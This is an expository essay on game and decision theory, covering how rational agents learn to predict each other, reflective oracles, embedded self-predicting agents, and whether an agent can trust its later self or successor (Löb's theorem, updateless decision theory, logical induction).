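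In matching pennies, the method deletes nothing. Alice might show heads because she expects Bob to show heads. He would do that if he expected tails from her, and she would show tails if she expected tails from him. He would show tails if he expected heads from her, and the chain then repeats. Everyone in this chain is rational, but their expectations can't all be correct.

It also deletes nothing in the battle of the sexes, which *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) uses as an illustration. Alice and Bob each go to the opera or to the football. If both go to the opera, Alice gets 2 and Bob gets 1. If both go to the football, these payoffs are reversed. If they go to different places, both get nothing. As in the Stag Hunt, Alice can't work out what Bob will do just from knowing that he is rational.

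### What it takes to reach a Nash equilibrium

This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, both players go to the same place. In the third, each goes to their own favourite two-thirds of the time, so they miss each other five times in nine and average a payoff of only 2/3 each. Even if Alice knew they would play some Nash equilibrium, she couldn't tell which.

Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger worked out in 1995 what players have to know to be in one at all. For two players, it is enough that each knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's forecast. The proof is short:

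1. Alice knows what Bob expects of her, and knows that he will best-respond to it. So any act she thinks he might take is a best response to his forecast.
2. In the same way, any act that Bob thinks Alice might take is a best response to her forecast.
3. If each forecast is treated as a strategy that picks acts with those probabilities, the two strategies are best responses to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium.

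The forecasts form the equilibrium, and the players' acts may look different. In matching pennies, each player must forecast even odds, but Alice may have already decided on heads. With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger needed the stronger assumptions that the players start from the same probabilities and that their forecasts are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

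For someone who accepts only rationality claims, the hard part is knowing what Bob expects Alice to do. A model of Bob's beliefs could include this forecast, but Bob gets it from his own model of Alice, which has to include what she expects of him. So neither agent can look up the answer in a finished model of the other.

### Learning from repeated play

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that learning can solve this problem, given one important assumption. Alice and Bob play the same game repeatedly, and each knows their own payoffs and sees everything the other does. Alice assigns a probability to each strategy Bob might be using and updates these probabilities as they play, as she did with the types of doctor. She does whatever maximises her expected payoff over the rest of the game, with later payoffs counting for less. Bob does the same.

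The assumption, called a "grain of truth", is that Alice and Bob each start by giving some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. Their forecasts of future play then become as accurate as one likes, and they eventually play something very close to a Nash equilibrium.

Even a small starting probability on Bob's true strategy is enough for Alice to learn to predict him, because that probability can grow only by a limited factor. Whenever the true strategy made Bob's latest act more likely than Alice's overall forecast did, her probability for that strategy rises by the same ratio. If it starts at 1/1,024, it can grow by at most a factor of 1,024 over the whole game, because it can't exceed 1. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, state the general bound that the total expected error, measured on a logarithmic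 scale, is at most −log of the starting probability. Here that is 10 bits over infinitely many rounds, so almost all of her forecasts must be nearly perfect.

But the players' beliefs need to be accurate only about what actually happens. Alice may remain quite wrong about how Bob would react to something she never does, because she never sees his reaction. Kalai and Lehrer call the result a subjective equilibrium, in which each player best-responds to their own beliefs and nothing they see contradicts those beliefs. When players know their payoffs and see each other's acts, there is always a Nash equilibrium that would produce the same play, despite these mistakes.

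This fails when Alice also has to learn what her acts are worth. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent convinced that any change in its behaviour would lead to disaster. Its best response is never to change, so it never gets the evidence that would correct this belief.

### The grain of truth problem

Wyeth and colleagues retell an example from Kalai and Lehrer that illustrates how Alice could be sure of having a grain of truth. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player thinks the other will either cooperate for ever or start defecting at some unknown round and never stop. Each also expects the other to defect for ever once either of them has defected.

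Once anyone has defected, Alice should therefore defect for ever too. Before that, she has to decide when, if ever, to stop cooperating. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before: 1 each if both cooperate, 0 each if both defect, and 2 for the defector and −1 for the cooperator if only one defects. Suppose also that each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, and that Alice thinks Bob will never defect if he doesn't defect now. Cooperating for ever is then worth 10 to her if he cooperates and −1 if he defects now, while defecting at once is worth 2 if he cooperates and 0 if he defects. She should defect only if she thinks it more than 89% likely that he is about to. Whatever she believes about Bob's timing, her best strategy is either to cooperate up to some round and then defect, or never to defect first. Bob already considered that strategy possible, and Alice likewise already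 considered Bob's best strategy possible, so both players' beliefs have a grain of truth.

The example works because the players consider so few strategies. If Bob might also forgive a defection, Alice's best response may be a strategy he hasn't considered. He can add it to his list, but this changes his beliefs and may change his own best response to one that isn't on her list. She adds that, her best response changes, and the cycle repeats. Meulemans and colleagues describe this circularity as the core of the problem. To escape it, the players need a list that already includes the best responses to beliefs about the strategies on it.

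The list of all computer programs fails as a candidate because an agent that learns to predict every program can't be on the list itself. If the agent were a program, Bob could be a program that runs it, finds which side of the coin it gives the higher probability, and shows the other side. A list of all possible strategies, computable or not, also fails, because there are uncountably many and no one can give each of them a positive probability.

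In 1997, John Nachbar proved that in many repeated games, if players can learn to predict a varied enough set of strategies, in a sense he made precise, the players' best responses fall outside that set. In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young studied games like matching pennies in which small random amounts change the payoffs at the start, and each player sees only their own payoffs. Roughly, almost any forecast then gives a player a strict preference for heads or tails, so the player has no reason to choose at random, and the other player can exploit any pattern. Foster and Young proved that in some games, perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use.

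### Reflective oracles

The first solution for a large class of strategies used a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described in 2015. In computer science, an oracle is something a program can consult for answers that no program could work out. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. A program gives it the description of some program, an input, a possible output and a number p between 0 and 1, and asks whether the described program, run on that input, produces that output with probability greater than p.

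- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If it is below p, the oracle answers no.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of a yes.

(If a program might run for ever without an output, the oracle shares out the missing probability among the possible outputs and answers accordingly.)

The third rule prevents a contradiction. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it is itself more than 50% likely to print A, then prints B if the answer is yes and A if the answer is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always gave the same answer, whether yes or no. But if it says yes half the time, the program prints A exactly half the time, and the third rule allows a random answer at that probability. No other frequency works. If the oracle said yes 70% of the time, for example, the program would print A only 30% of the time, so the oracle should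 always have said no.

Alice and Bob can now play matching pennies without simulating each other. Alice asks the oracle whether Bob is more than 50% likely to show heads, and shows heads if it answers yes. Bob asks the same about Alice, and shows tails if it answers yes. If Bob were more likely to show heads, the oracle would always answer yes to Alice, and she would always show heads. It would then always answer yes to Bob, and he would always show tails, contradicting the assumption. A similar contradiction arises if Bob is more likely to show tails. So each must show heads exactly half the time. Neither program tosses a coin, so the randomness comes entirely from the oracle's answers.

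The same device gives the players a grain of truth:

1. List every program that can consult the oracle, and treat each as a strategy. The list includes all ordinary programs, which just never ask it anything.
2. Give each strategy on the list some positive probability. With the oracle's help, a program can work out the resulting forecast as precisely as it likes, by asking whether a probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on.
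3. To compare two acts, write a program that prints A with a probability above one half exactly when the first act has the higher expected payoff, and ask the oracle about that program. If the acts are equally good, the oracle may answer at random.
4. An agent that chooses in this way is itself a program that consults the oracle. So its strategy is on the list, and the others gave it a positive probability from the start.

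In 2016, Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to build a class of strategies of this kind. They also showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning an ordinary program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though there is generally no way to tell when it has. According to Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, the 2016 paper focused on players who don't know what game they are in, and did not correctly state or prove a full solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

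The 2025 paper supplies such a list of strategies. If players know the game and repeat it for ever, and their beliefs cover the strategies on this list, they come to play something very close to a Nash equilibrium. If they don't know the game, they need a method called Thompson sampling. Each player picks a hypothesis at random, favouring more probable ones, acts for a while as though it were true, and then picks again. This makes players try actions that look bad given their current beliefs, so fear of disaster doesn't permanently stop them from trying those actions. Wyeth and colleagues prove that, with certain limit-computable strategies of this kind, the probability that each player is close to a best response tends to 1 in any computable game.

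These results don't contradict Foster and Young's earlier impossibility theorem. Foster and Young drew payoffs from a continuous range, where almost no number has a finite description, whereas Wyeth and colleagues consider only games and strategies that programs can specify.

These results also don't show that real agents will learn to predict each other. They set no limit on how long the guesses take to settle, and they require all the players to consult the same oracle. In a single round of the battle of the sexes, Alice should go to the opera if she thinks Bob is more than 1/3 likely to go, and he should go if he thinks she is more than 2/3 likely to. With one reflective oracle, both go to the opera. With another, both go to the football, and with a third, they miss each other with probability 5/9. All three oracles answer every question correctly. By sharing an oracle, Alice and Bob have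 in effect already agreed which equilibrium to expect, and real agents would have to reach that agreement in some other way.

### Agents that predict themselves

So far, Alice has had beliefs about Bob and has treated her own choice as separate from them. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that instead form beliefs about whole "universes", which are hypotheses that give probabilities for everything the agent will do and observe. They call such an agent "embedded", and call an agent "decoupled" if it keeps its own choices out of its beliefs about the world.

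An embedded agent learns from its own acts. If h is the history so far, a is Alice's act, b is Bob's, and w(λ | h) is the probability she gives to universe λ, then

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / Σ_λ′ w(λ′ | h) × λ′(a | h)

P(b | h, a) = Σ_λ w(λ | h, a) × λ(b | h)

For example, suppose Alice considers two universes equally likely. In one, she and Bob each cooperate with probability 0.9, and in the other, with probability 0.1, choosing independently in both. If she cooperates, the first universe becomes 90% likely, so Bob's probability of cooperating is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she defects, it is 0.18. In a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 to her and defecting is worth 2 × 0.18 = 0.36. A decoupled agent with the same opinion of Bob would put his probability of cooperating at 0.5 either way, so cooperating would be worth 0 and defecting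 1.

Alice's act doesn't influence Bob's in either universe. It is evidence about him only because she is unsure which universe she is in, and she and Bob are alike in both. Meulemans and colleagues give two common reasons why agents are alike. They may have the same origin, as when companies run many copies of one AI model or when animals share genes, or they may have found the same solution to a similar problem. Meulemans and colleagues also argue that Occam's razor favours similarity, because a universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents. They prove that, under a standard prior that favours simpler universes, an agent's own policy always carries some information about the rest of the world.

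This is evidential decision theory applied to a sequence of choices. Meulemans and colleagues say they could have used causal decision theory, under which the agent would update only on what it observes. They chose the evidential theory because it allows new ways to cooperate and because it fits current AI models, which predict what comes next from everything that came before, including their own outputs. The choice of theory makes no difference if an agent's beliefs about its policy are independent of its beliefs about its surroundings. Such an agent behaves exactly like a decoupled agent, and in repeated games it approaches a Nash equilibrium, as Kalai and Lehrer found.

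#### From suspicion to cooperation

In their main example, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly without knowing that they are identical, and each cares only about the current round. Each begins with probability α that the other is an exact copy. Otherwise, it thinks the other's policy is an independent draw from the same pool of policies. Let m_k be the share of the pool that defects in each of the first k rounds if the other player does too. After k rounds of mutual defection,

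P(copy) = α / (α + (1 − α) × m_k)

This rises with k because a copy always makes the same choice, whereas two unrelated players would often have chosen differently. With these payoffs, an agent should cooperate once it thinks a copy more than 50% likely. (If players who aren't copies match half the time, this is the earlier threshold of a 75% chance of a match.)

Suppose half the pool defects in the first round, 35% defects in both of the first two rounds, and 20% would defect forever. The table shows each agent's probability that the other is a copy.

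| | Before round 1 | Before round 2 | Before round 3 | If both defect for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.55 | – |
| α = 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.34 | approaches 0.47 |

With α at 0.30, both defect twice and then cooperate forever. With α at 0.15, they defect forever. In general, they end up cooperating only if α is above m/(1 + m), where m is the share of the pool that would always defect. Here the threshold is 1/6. So the outcome depends on a probability the agents held before they had any evidence about each other. Meulemans and colleagues think that Occam's razor justifies a large α, but agents with a small α aren't making a reasoning mistake, and their forecasts end up just as accurate.

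The agents in this example also have the same beliefs and break ties in the same way, so they always match. If Bob weren't a copy, he could defect in the third round and gain 2 while Alice lost 1. She would then know that he wasn't a copy and would defect from then on, so he could do this only once. If Alice thought Bob was merely similar to her, she couldn't draw such a firm conclusion from his defection.

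#### Beliefs about acts never taken

Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its acts are linked to those of others, and what happens doesn't contradict those beliefs. The theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which every agent sees every act. It requires a grain of truth and a "grain of uncertainty", which means that the agent must give every history and every act positive probability. If an agent gave one of its own acts zero probability, it would have to divide by zero to work out what Bob would do if it took that act.

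As an agent learns its own habits, that uncertainty shrinks towards zero. Suppose Alice believes that she and Bob will both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. However small ε is, she expects Bob to defect if she does, so she should cooperate. If she instead assigned probability ε to defecting while Bob cooperates, she would expect a payoff of 2 from defecting, so she should defect. As ε approaches zero, both sets of beliefs approach certainty that Alice and Bob will cooperate. While she keeps cooperating, she cannot learn from observation which set is right.

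This is like the case of the agent that feared disaster, except that here the untested belief leads to a better result. So Alice can learn to predict Bob perfectly without learning whether it is rational to cooperate with him.

Meulemans and colleagues define a second idea, an embedded equilibrium, to judge such beliefs from outside. In this equilibrium, all the agents know which similarities between them are possible and how likely each is, for instance because they are related or because a designer has made them play against copies. They use these probabilities to work out what would happen if one of them deviated. Mutual cooperation between twins can be an embedded equilibrium. It can't be a correlated equilibrium, an older idea of Aumann's in which players get private signals before they choose, because a player who ignores a signal in that equilibrium doesn't expect the others to act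 differently.

Agents that predict themselves need a grain of truth about themselves as well. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can provide it. They also prove that an alternative exists, which they call a reflective universal inductor: a prediction method that covers universes containing agents that use the same method. They present the resulting agents as an ideal for studying practical systems, which could only approximate them.

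### When two agents act as one

If two agents predict each other well enough, it may be simpler to model them as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues propose that a group counts as a collective agent if a model that replaces the group with one rational agent correctly predicts what the group does. The model must also predict how the group responds when someone changes the payoffs or other parts of the situation.

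Their simplest example comes from machine learning. A program called a critic predicts the reward from each act, and another called an actor takes the act with the highest predicted reward. The critic aims to predict accurately and the actor aims to get a high prediction, so neither aims at the reward itself. But if a change in the world makes a different act more rewarding, the critic revises its predictions and the actor switches. A single agent that wanted the reward would also switch, so the pair passes the test.

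Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. When the median vote decided the level, this reduced the average error by 89% compared with assuming that nothing would change. When a random citizen decided for each country, the error rose by 9%. The countries were simple, and they offer the simulation only as a proof of concept, but it shows how a group's voting procedure can determine whether its behaviour looks like an agent's.

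Two agents that share an aim can't always be modelled as one agent. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose 0 or 1. They get 2 each if both choose 1, 1 each if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent choosing for both would pick 1 and 1. But if Alice expects Bob to choose 0, her best response is 0, and the same is true for Bob, so two best-responders with correct forecasts can get stuck on the worse outcome. The single-agent model fails the test because it predicts only that both choose 1, while the real pair could also both choose 0.

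It passes if Alice and Bob follow what Jørgensen and colleagues call first-mover rationality, which means choosing as though the others will see the choice and best-respond to it. Alice and Bob each expect the other to follow them in choosing 1, so both choose 1. Neither actually moves first, but each predicts the other's choice correctly.

This depends on the agents wanting the same thing. In the battle of the sexes, if Alice and Bob both act as first movers, she goes to the opera and he goes to the football, each wrongly expecting the other to follow, and both get nothing. In Chicken, each goes straight because they expect the other to swerve, and they crash.

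## Trusting a later self or a successor

An agent and its later self usually want the same things, so trust should be easier between them than between two players of Chicken. Suppose Alice is a doctor in the morning, and Bob is either the same doctor in the afternoon or a program she wrote to take over from her. Alice knows that Bob will choose rationally. Is that enough for her to leave his choices alone, or might she still want to bind him in advance?

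In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that Alice trusts Bob if she wouldn't prefer to modify him, given the chance. Whether she trusts him can depend on which modifications she could make. A design "tiles" if agents with that design trust their later selves in this sense, so that the design repeats over time as a tile repeats across a floor. Demski and colleagues want to know whether an AI system that could rewrite itself would keep its safeguards, and when people could justifiably trust such a system. They present their theorems as preliminary sketches, far from practical advice.

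### The Vingean principle

Alice often can't check Bob's choices one at a time, because if she could work out everything he would do, he wouldn't be any smarter than she is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle in 2013, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts a military drone with an artificial general. Engineers might verify that the drone will obey its rules of engagement, but nobody could list in advance the orders the general will give during a war.

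So Alice has to rely on general facts about how Bob chooses. A rationality claim is general in this way, since she can accept that he will do whatever is rational without knowing which action that is.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob each act only after proving, from the same axioms, that the act is safe. Alice would like to argue that whatever Bob does will be safe, because he acts only when he has a proof of safety and whatever has a proof is true. The problem is her assumption that whatever has a proof is true.

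Löb's theorem concerns any axioms strong enough to describe their own proofs. If they prove "if Q has a proof, then Q is true", they also prove Q. Axioms that proved this about every sentence would therefore prove every sentence, including "1 = 2" and "this poison is safe". The theorem's own proof is fairly short:

1. Suppose the axioms prove "if Q has a proof, then Q is true". Logicians have a standard way to write a sentence L that amounts to "if L has a proof, then Q is true".
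2. If L has a proof, the axioms prove what L says. They also prove that L has a proof, because checking a proof is mechanical. Putting these together gives a proof of Q.
3. So if L has a proof, then Q has a proof, and by the supposition Q is true. But "if L has a proof, then Q is true" is L itself, so this argument has just proved L.
4. L therefore has a proof, and by step 2 so does Q.

Alice can avoid this problem if Bob's axioms are weaker than hers. For instance, if she uses ZFC, she can trust a Bob who uses Peano arithmetic. But Bob has the same problem with his own successor, which would need even weaker axioms.

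Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing, also in 2013, that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. If "has a proof" is replaced with "has a probability of at least 90%", step 2 needs an agent that gives L a probability of 90% to be certain that it does so. But agents that reason about their own probabilities can avoid contradiction by knowing them only approximately. Such an agent might be certain only that L's probability is at least 89.9%. The argument then fails, because L is about a probability of at least 90%.

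The probabilistic version also has a counterexample. An agent that gives nearly 100% probability to "1 is not 2" can be certain that it gives less than 90% to "1 = 2", so it can safely accept "if I am at least 90% sure that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2", because the condition is false. An agent that relies on proof can't do the same, since consistent axioms of this kind can't prove that "1 = 2" is unprovable from them.

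This removes an obstacle but doesn't give Alice a reason to trust Bob, and Armstrong didn't offer a positive theorem. The institute also warns in its agenda that many of the same problems carried over to early attempts to combine logic with probability.

### A rational later self that Alice would change

Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging (2009) shows that Alice may want to change a later self whose reasoning she can't fault. In it, Omega, who predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks Bob for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives him $100 only if he would have paid after heads.

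Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10, so causal and evidential decision theory both tell Bob to refuse. Alice is the same person before the toss, and she would spend up to $45 to make him pay. She would believe Bob if he said the coin had landed heads, and she wants money as much as he does, but she would still override his choice, even though it is rational on his information.

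Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes the conflict by having Bob choose the response that would have looked best before he learned anything. Bob therefore pays, and Alice doesn't need to bind him.

Bob should still use evidence sometimes. Suppose the coin is biased, with every bias equally likely at the start, and Omega lets him watch some practice tosses. If Omega bases its prediction on what Bob would do after seeing those same tosses, he should pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. Ten heads in a row would raise it to 11/12, so he should refuse. But if Omega averages over everything he might have seen, he should pay whatever the practice tosses showed. Demski and colleagues conclude that an updateless agent should use a piece of evidence when Omega also uses it to make its prediction.

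### Fairness and coordination

Dai proposed two versions of the theory. Let p be the agent's original beliefs, u its utility and o an observation. Version 1.0 chooses one response at a time:

response to o = the act a with the highest E_p(u | my response to o is a)

Version 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once:

policy = the π with the highest E_p(u | my policy is π)

They can differ when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter offers an agent a red button and a green one, erases its memory of which it pressed, then tells it that this is the second try and offers the buttons again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. Version 1.1 presses green twice. Version 1.0 treats its other choice as something to predict, and presses red if it thinks that choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red.

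Either version can trust itself only if the environment is fair, because an unfair one could punish agents that leave themselves unmodified. Demski and colleagues count a problem as fair if the outcome depends on what the agent does, not on how it thinks. A fair problem can punish an agent for walking east, for example, but not for running on the wrong kind of processor. Their Policy Fairness assumption is that two policies are equally good if they produce the same outward behaviour.

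Their first theorem is that version 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that modifies the agent. Any such policy can be matched with one in which Alice only pretends to alter Bob, and Bob does what the alteration would have made him do. For example, a robot might wave a soldering iron over its circuits without touching them. The behaviour is the same, so the two policies are equally good by Policy Fairness, and Alice gains nothing by modifying Bob.

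Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because Alice settles all of Bob's choices herself and never has to trust him. A realistic agent couldn't settle everything in one calculation. Version 1.0 looks more promising, since it makes each choice while uncertain about the others. But it might want to turn itself into version 1.1 to escape cases like the red button, so the second theorem also assumes Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, then each of its acts looks at least as good when considered alone. The assumption fails for an agent stuck on red, because pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but pressing green once looks worse.

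Given both assumptions, version 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself either:

1. Suppose that, after some observation, a modifying act looks strictly better than every act that leaves the agent alone. The agent's policy then includes that modifying act.
2. Consider the policy that produces the same behaviour by pretending. By Policy Fairness it is just as good.
3. By Policy Coordination, the pretending act must look at least as good as the modifying one. But pretending leaves the agent alone, which contradicts the first step.

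Here Alice trusts Bob largely because the theorem assumes that she isn't in one of the traps that would make her distrust him. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

### Faith in Joint Argmax

In their third theorem, Alice reasons about how Bob decides. The theorem again concerns version 1.0 and uses five assumptions, stated here for the case where Alice makes one choice now and Bob makes one later. "Argmax" means the option that makes a quantity as large as possible.

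- **Limited Self-Modification.** A modification changes only one of Bob's choices, and can't force him to carry out another modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Forcing Bob to do b is worth the same as pretending to force him, given that he does b anyway.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** Alice is certain that Bob will do whatever version 1.0 recommends, but she needn't know what that is.
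- **Action Coordination.** She is certain that the act that looks best for Bob on its own is also his part of the best pair of acts for the two of them, where her own act leaves him unmodified.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Suppose all she knows about Bob's choice is that he will do his part of the best pair, whatever that is. She then expects at least as much as she would from the best pair if someone told her which acts were in it.

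If a is Alice's act and b is Bob's, the last assumption is

max over a of E_p(u | a, and Bob does his part of the best pair) ≥ max over a and b of E_p(u | a and b)

The proof follows the value of forcing Bob to do some act b:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, forcing him is worth the same as pretending to, given that he does b anyway.
2. Pretending followed by b is one possible pair, so it is worth no more than the best pair.
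3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, Alice can expect at least as much as the best pair would give her from her own best act, knowing only that Bob will do his part.
4. By Action Coordination, his part is whatever looks best for him on its own.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, she already knew that he would do that. So the value she has reached is just the value of her best act that leaves him alone, and forcing him can't be worth more.

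Alice never has to work out what Bob will do, so the theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle. But it rules out only a strict preference for modifying Bob over leaving him as he is, and she might still modify him if the two options tied.

Demski and colleagues see Faith in Joint Argmax as a weak point. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". Suppose Bob will choose among a thousand treatments that Alice has no time to compare. She estimates that the best is worth 90, and the assumption requires her to expect at least 90 from whichever treatment ranks highest. Suppose instead she thinks there is a one in sixteen chance that the highest-ranked treatment is worth only 10, and that it is otherwise worth 90. She then expects 15/16 × 90 + 1/16 × 10 = 85, so forcing some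 particular choice looks better to her than letting Bob choose.

Demski and colleagues don't sort their assumptions into rationality claims and best-action claims, but the distinction helps to show where Alice's trust comes from. Knowledge of Decision Procedure is a rationality claim, because it specifies how Bob will choose but not how well the choice will go. Faith in Joint Argmax is a best-action claim about expected results, as in control endorsement, because it compares the results Alice expects from Bob's choice with those she expects from acts she could name. It can hold even when he gives the safe drug, so it is not a claim that his act will in fact turn out best. It concerns the average over his possible choices, and in this respect it is closer to total trust.

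If Alice could do any calculation instantly, the rationality claim would be enough. She and Bob have the same original beliefs and aims, so she would know which act had the highest expected utility, and the two sides of the inequality would be equal. The extra claim matters because she can't finish the calculation. She has to add an estimate of how good Bob's rational choices are, which she can't get from the fact that they are rational. With a successor whose beliefs or aims differed from hers, even unlimited computing power wouldn't make the two sides equal, as with the doctor who overrates his test.

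*Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes the assumption by letting Alice's expectation fall short by some ε. The other steps in the proof leave the error unchanged, so forcing Bob can look better than leaving him alone by at most ε. In the example ε is 5, so Alice won't modify Bob if the modification itself loses her more than 5. Doubts about whether Bob will find his best act, or whether it fits with hers, add further errors in the same way. Alice therefore doesn't need perfect faith, but she does need some reason to think the errors are small.

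### Learning to trust later beliefs

Experience may give an agent a reason to trust its later self. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues showed how an agent could learn this trust. A logical inductor is a program that gives probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it has more time to compute. Each probability can be treated as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Roughly, the prices must be set so that no trader with limited computing time could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

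*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, compares the program to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked claims that Srinivasa Ramanujan had reached without proof. After confirming enough of them, Hardy could believe new ones long before he could prove them. The program likewise learns to trust any efficient source of true theorems. If it kept pricing them well below $1, a trader could buy the tickets, wait for the proofs and repeat this forever.

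If its axioms are consistent, it also learns to expect that they will not produce a contradiction within any length of time that a program can specify. This is weaker than believing that they will never produce one, but it provides some of the confidence that Löb's theorem rules out for agents that rely on proof.

Trusting its own later beliefs takes more than expecting no change in them on average. Even a Bob who always gives 80% credence to the wrong one of two equally likely states passes that test, since his credence in each state averages 50%. A better condition is

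P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p, or very nearly

This resembles Dorst's Simple Trust, and it fails for sentences about the later beliefs themselves. Let φ be "Bob's credence in this sentence will be below 0.8". If Alice learns that his credence will be above 0.8, she knows that φ is false, so her credence in φ should be 0. She has learned a fact about Bob's credence that he couldn't take into account when forming it, but she hasn't found any fault in his reasoning.

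The solution is to tell her about Bob's credence less precisely. Garrabrant and colleagues replace the sharp threshold with a weight W that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a short range. For instance, it might be 0 at a credence of 0.80, one half at 0.805 and 1 from 0.81 upwards. Let T be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Their self-trust theorem says that, with an error that vanishes over time,

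E_now(T × W) ≥ p × E_now(W)

A logical inductor's credence in the troublesome sentence settles so close to 0.8 that it is hard to tell which side of 0.8 it will fall on. A sharp threshold would reveal the side and so settle whether the sentence is true, but the gradual one doesn't. Demski's belief endorsement has the same trouble with such sentences as a sharp threshold, because it supposes that Alice learns an exact credence.

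The theorem gives Alice grounds for relying on Bob's future beliefs, but not yet for leaving decisions to him. A logical inductor doesn't choose acts, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. Its earliest prices can be almost anything, so an updateless agent that relied on them would commit itself to whatever looked best under almost arbitrary beliefs. This is a severe form of the problem that arose with Agent Simulates Predictor, where a policy chosen too early could be foolish.

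Demski and colleagues face a further problem in combining the two theories. An updateless agent needs probabilities for its own later states of belief, but a sentence that lists all of a logical inductor's current prices is too long to have a price itself. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for such sentences that make a change of prices count as learning evidence. Demski and colleagues conjecture that such rules will lead to a more realistic tiling theorem, but they don't yet have one.

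### Trust from a track record

Alice could also judge Bob by how well things go when she does what he recommends. The bounded inductive agents that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer proposed in 2023 work in roughly this way. Such an agent faces a long series of decisions and considers many hypotheses. Each hypothesis recommends an act and promises a payoff. The agent estimates its own payoff in each round, and two conditions apply:

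- In the long run, its estimates can't exceed the payoffs it actually gets, on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it by following its recommendations. It may go on estimating less only if the hypothesis keeps falling short of its promises, so that its total shortfall grows without limit.

Suppose giving drug L to patients with a positive test earns an average reward of 90. If a hypothesis recommends L and predicts 95, the reward falls short by about 5 each time the agent tries the hypothesis, so the agent can dismiss it. If another hypothesis recommends L and predicts 89, the average reward exceeds the prediction, so the agent must eventually estimate its own reward at 89 or more. Since its estimates can't be too high on average, it must also earn at least 89 on average, either by giving L or by doing something better.

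Bob could be the source of such a hypothesis. Alice would need his recommendations and promises but not his reasons, so the Vingean principle would be no obstacle. She would need to accept only that following him had brought as much reward as he promised and that this was likely to continue, not that his choices were rational.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* uses these agents to argue that the error in Faith in Joint Argmax tends to zero on average if Alice and Bob face the same decision repeatedly and each pair of acts has a fixed average payoff. Occasional errors can still be large. If Alice underrated Bob by 5 in rounds 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and made no other errors, her average error over the thousand rounds would be only 0.02, but in each of those four rounds she would have wanted to override him.

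The version of the tiling theorem that removes the remaining errors also assumes that Bob's choice is independent of Alice's. Suppose her act X is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what Bob does, and her act Y is worth 0.8 or 0.1. X is better by 0.1 either way. But if Bob helps only when she does Y, X gives her 0.2 and Y gives her 0.8, much as in Newcomb's problem. One alternative is to settle for the best policy among those where this conflict doesn't arise. Another is for Alice to commit to trying every pair of acts infinitely often, but more and more rarely, so that she measures each pair directly and the loss from exploring shrinks toward zero.

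### Untried and irreversible acts

A track record covers only what someone has tried. If no hypothesis promises much for an act, Alice may never take it, so she won't find out if it is better than expected. If some hypothesis promises 1,000 for an untested drug, she has to give the drug to patients before she can dismiss the promise, and keep giving it for as long as the hypothesis promises more than her own estimate. Such testing is tolerable when failure means a partial cure, but not when it means death.

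An agent can also learn the wrong policy from its results. Suppose Omega repeats the counterfactual mugging many times, and Bob judges each act by the payoff that follows it in the same round. Whenever he pays, he loses $10. The $100 comes only in rounds where Omega asks him for nothing, so he never counts it in favour of paying. He will learn to refuse, and his record of individual acts will support refusing, though paying would have earned him $45 a round on average.

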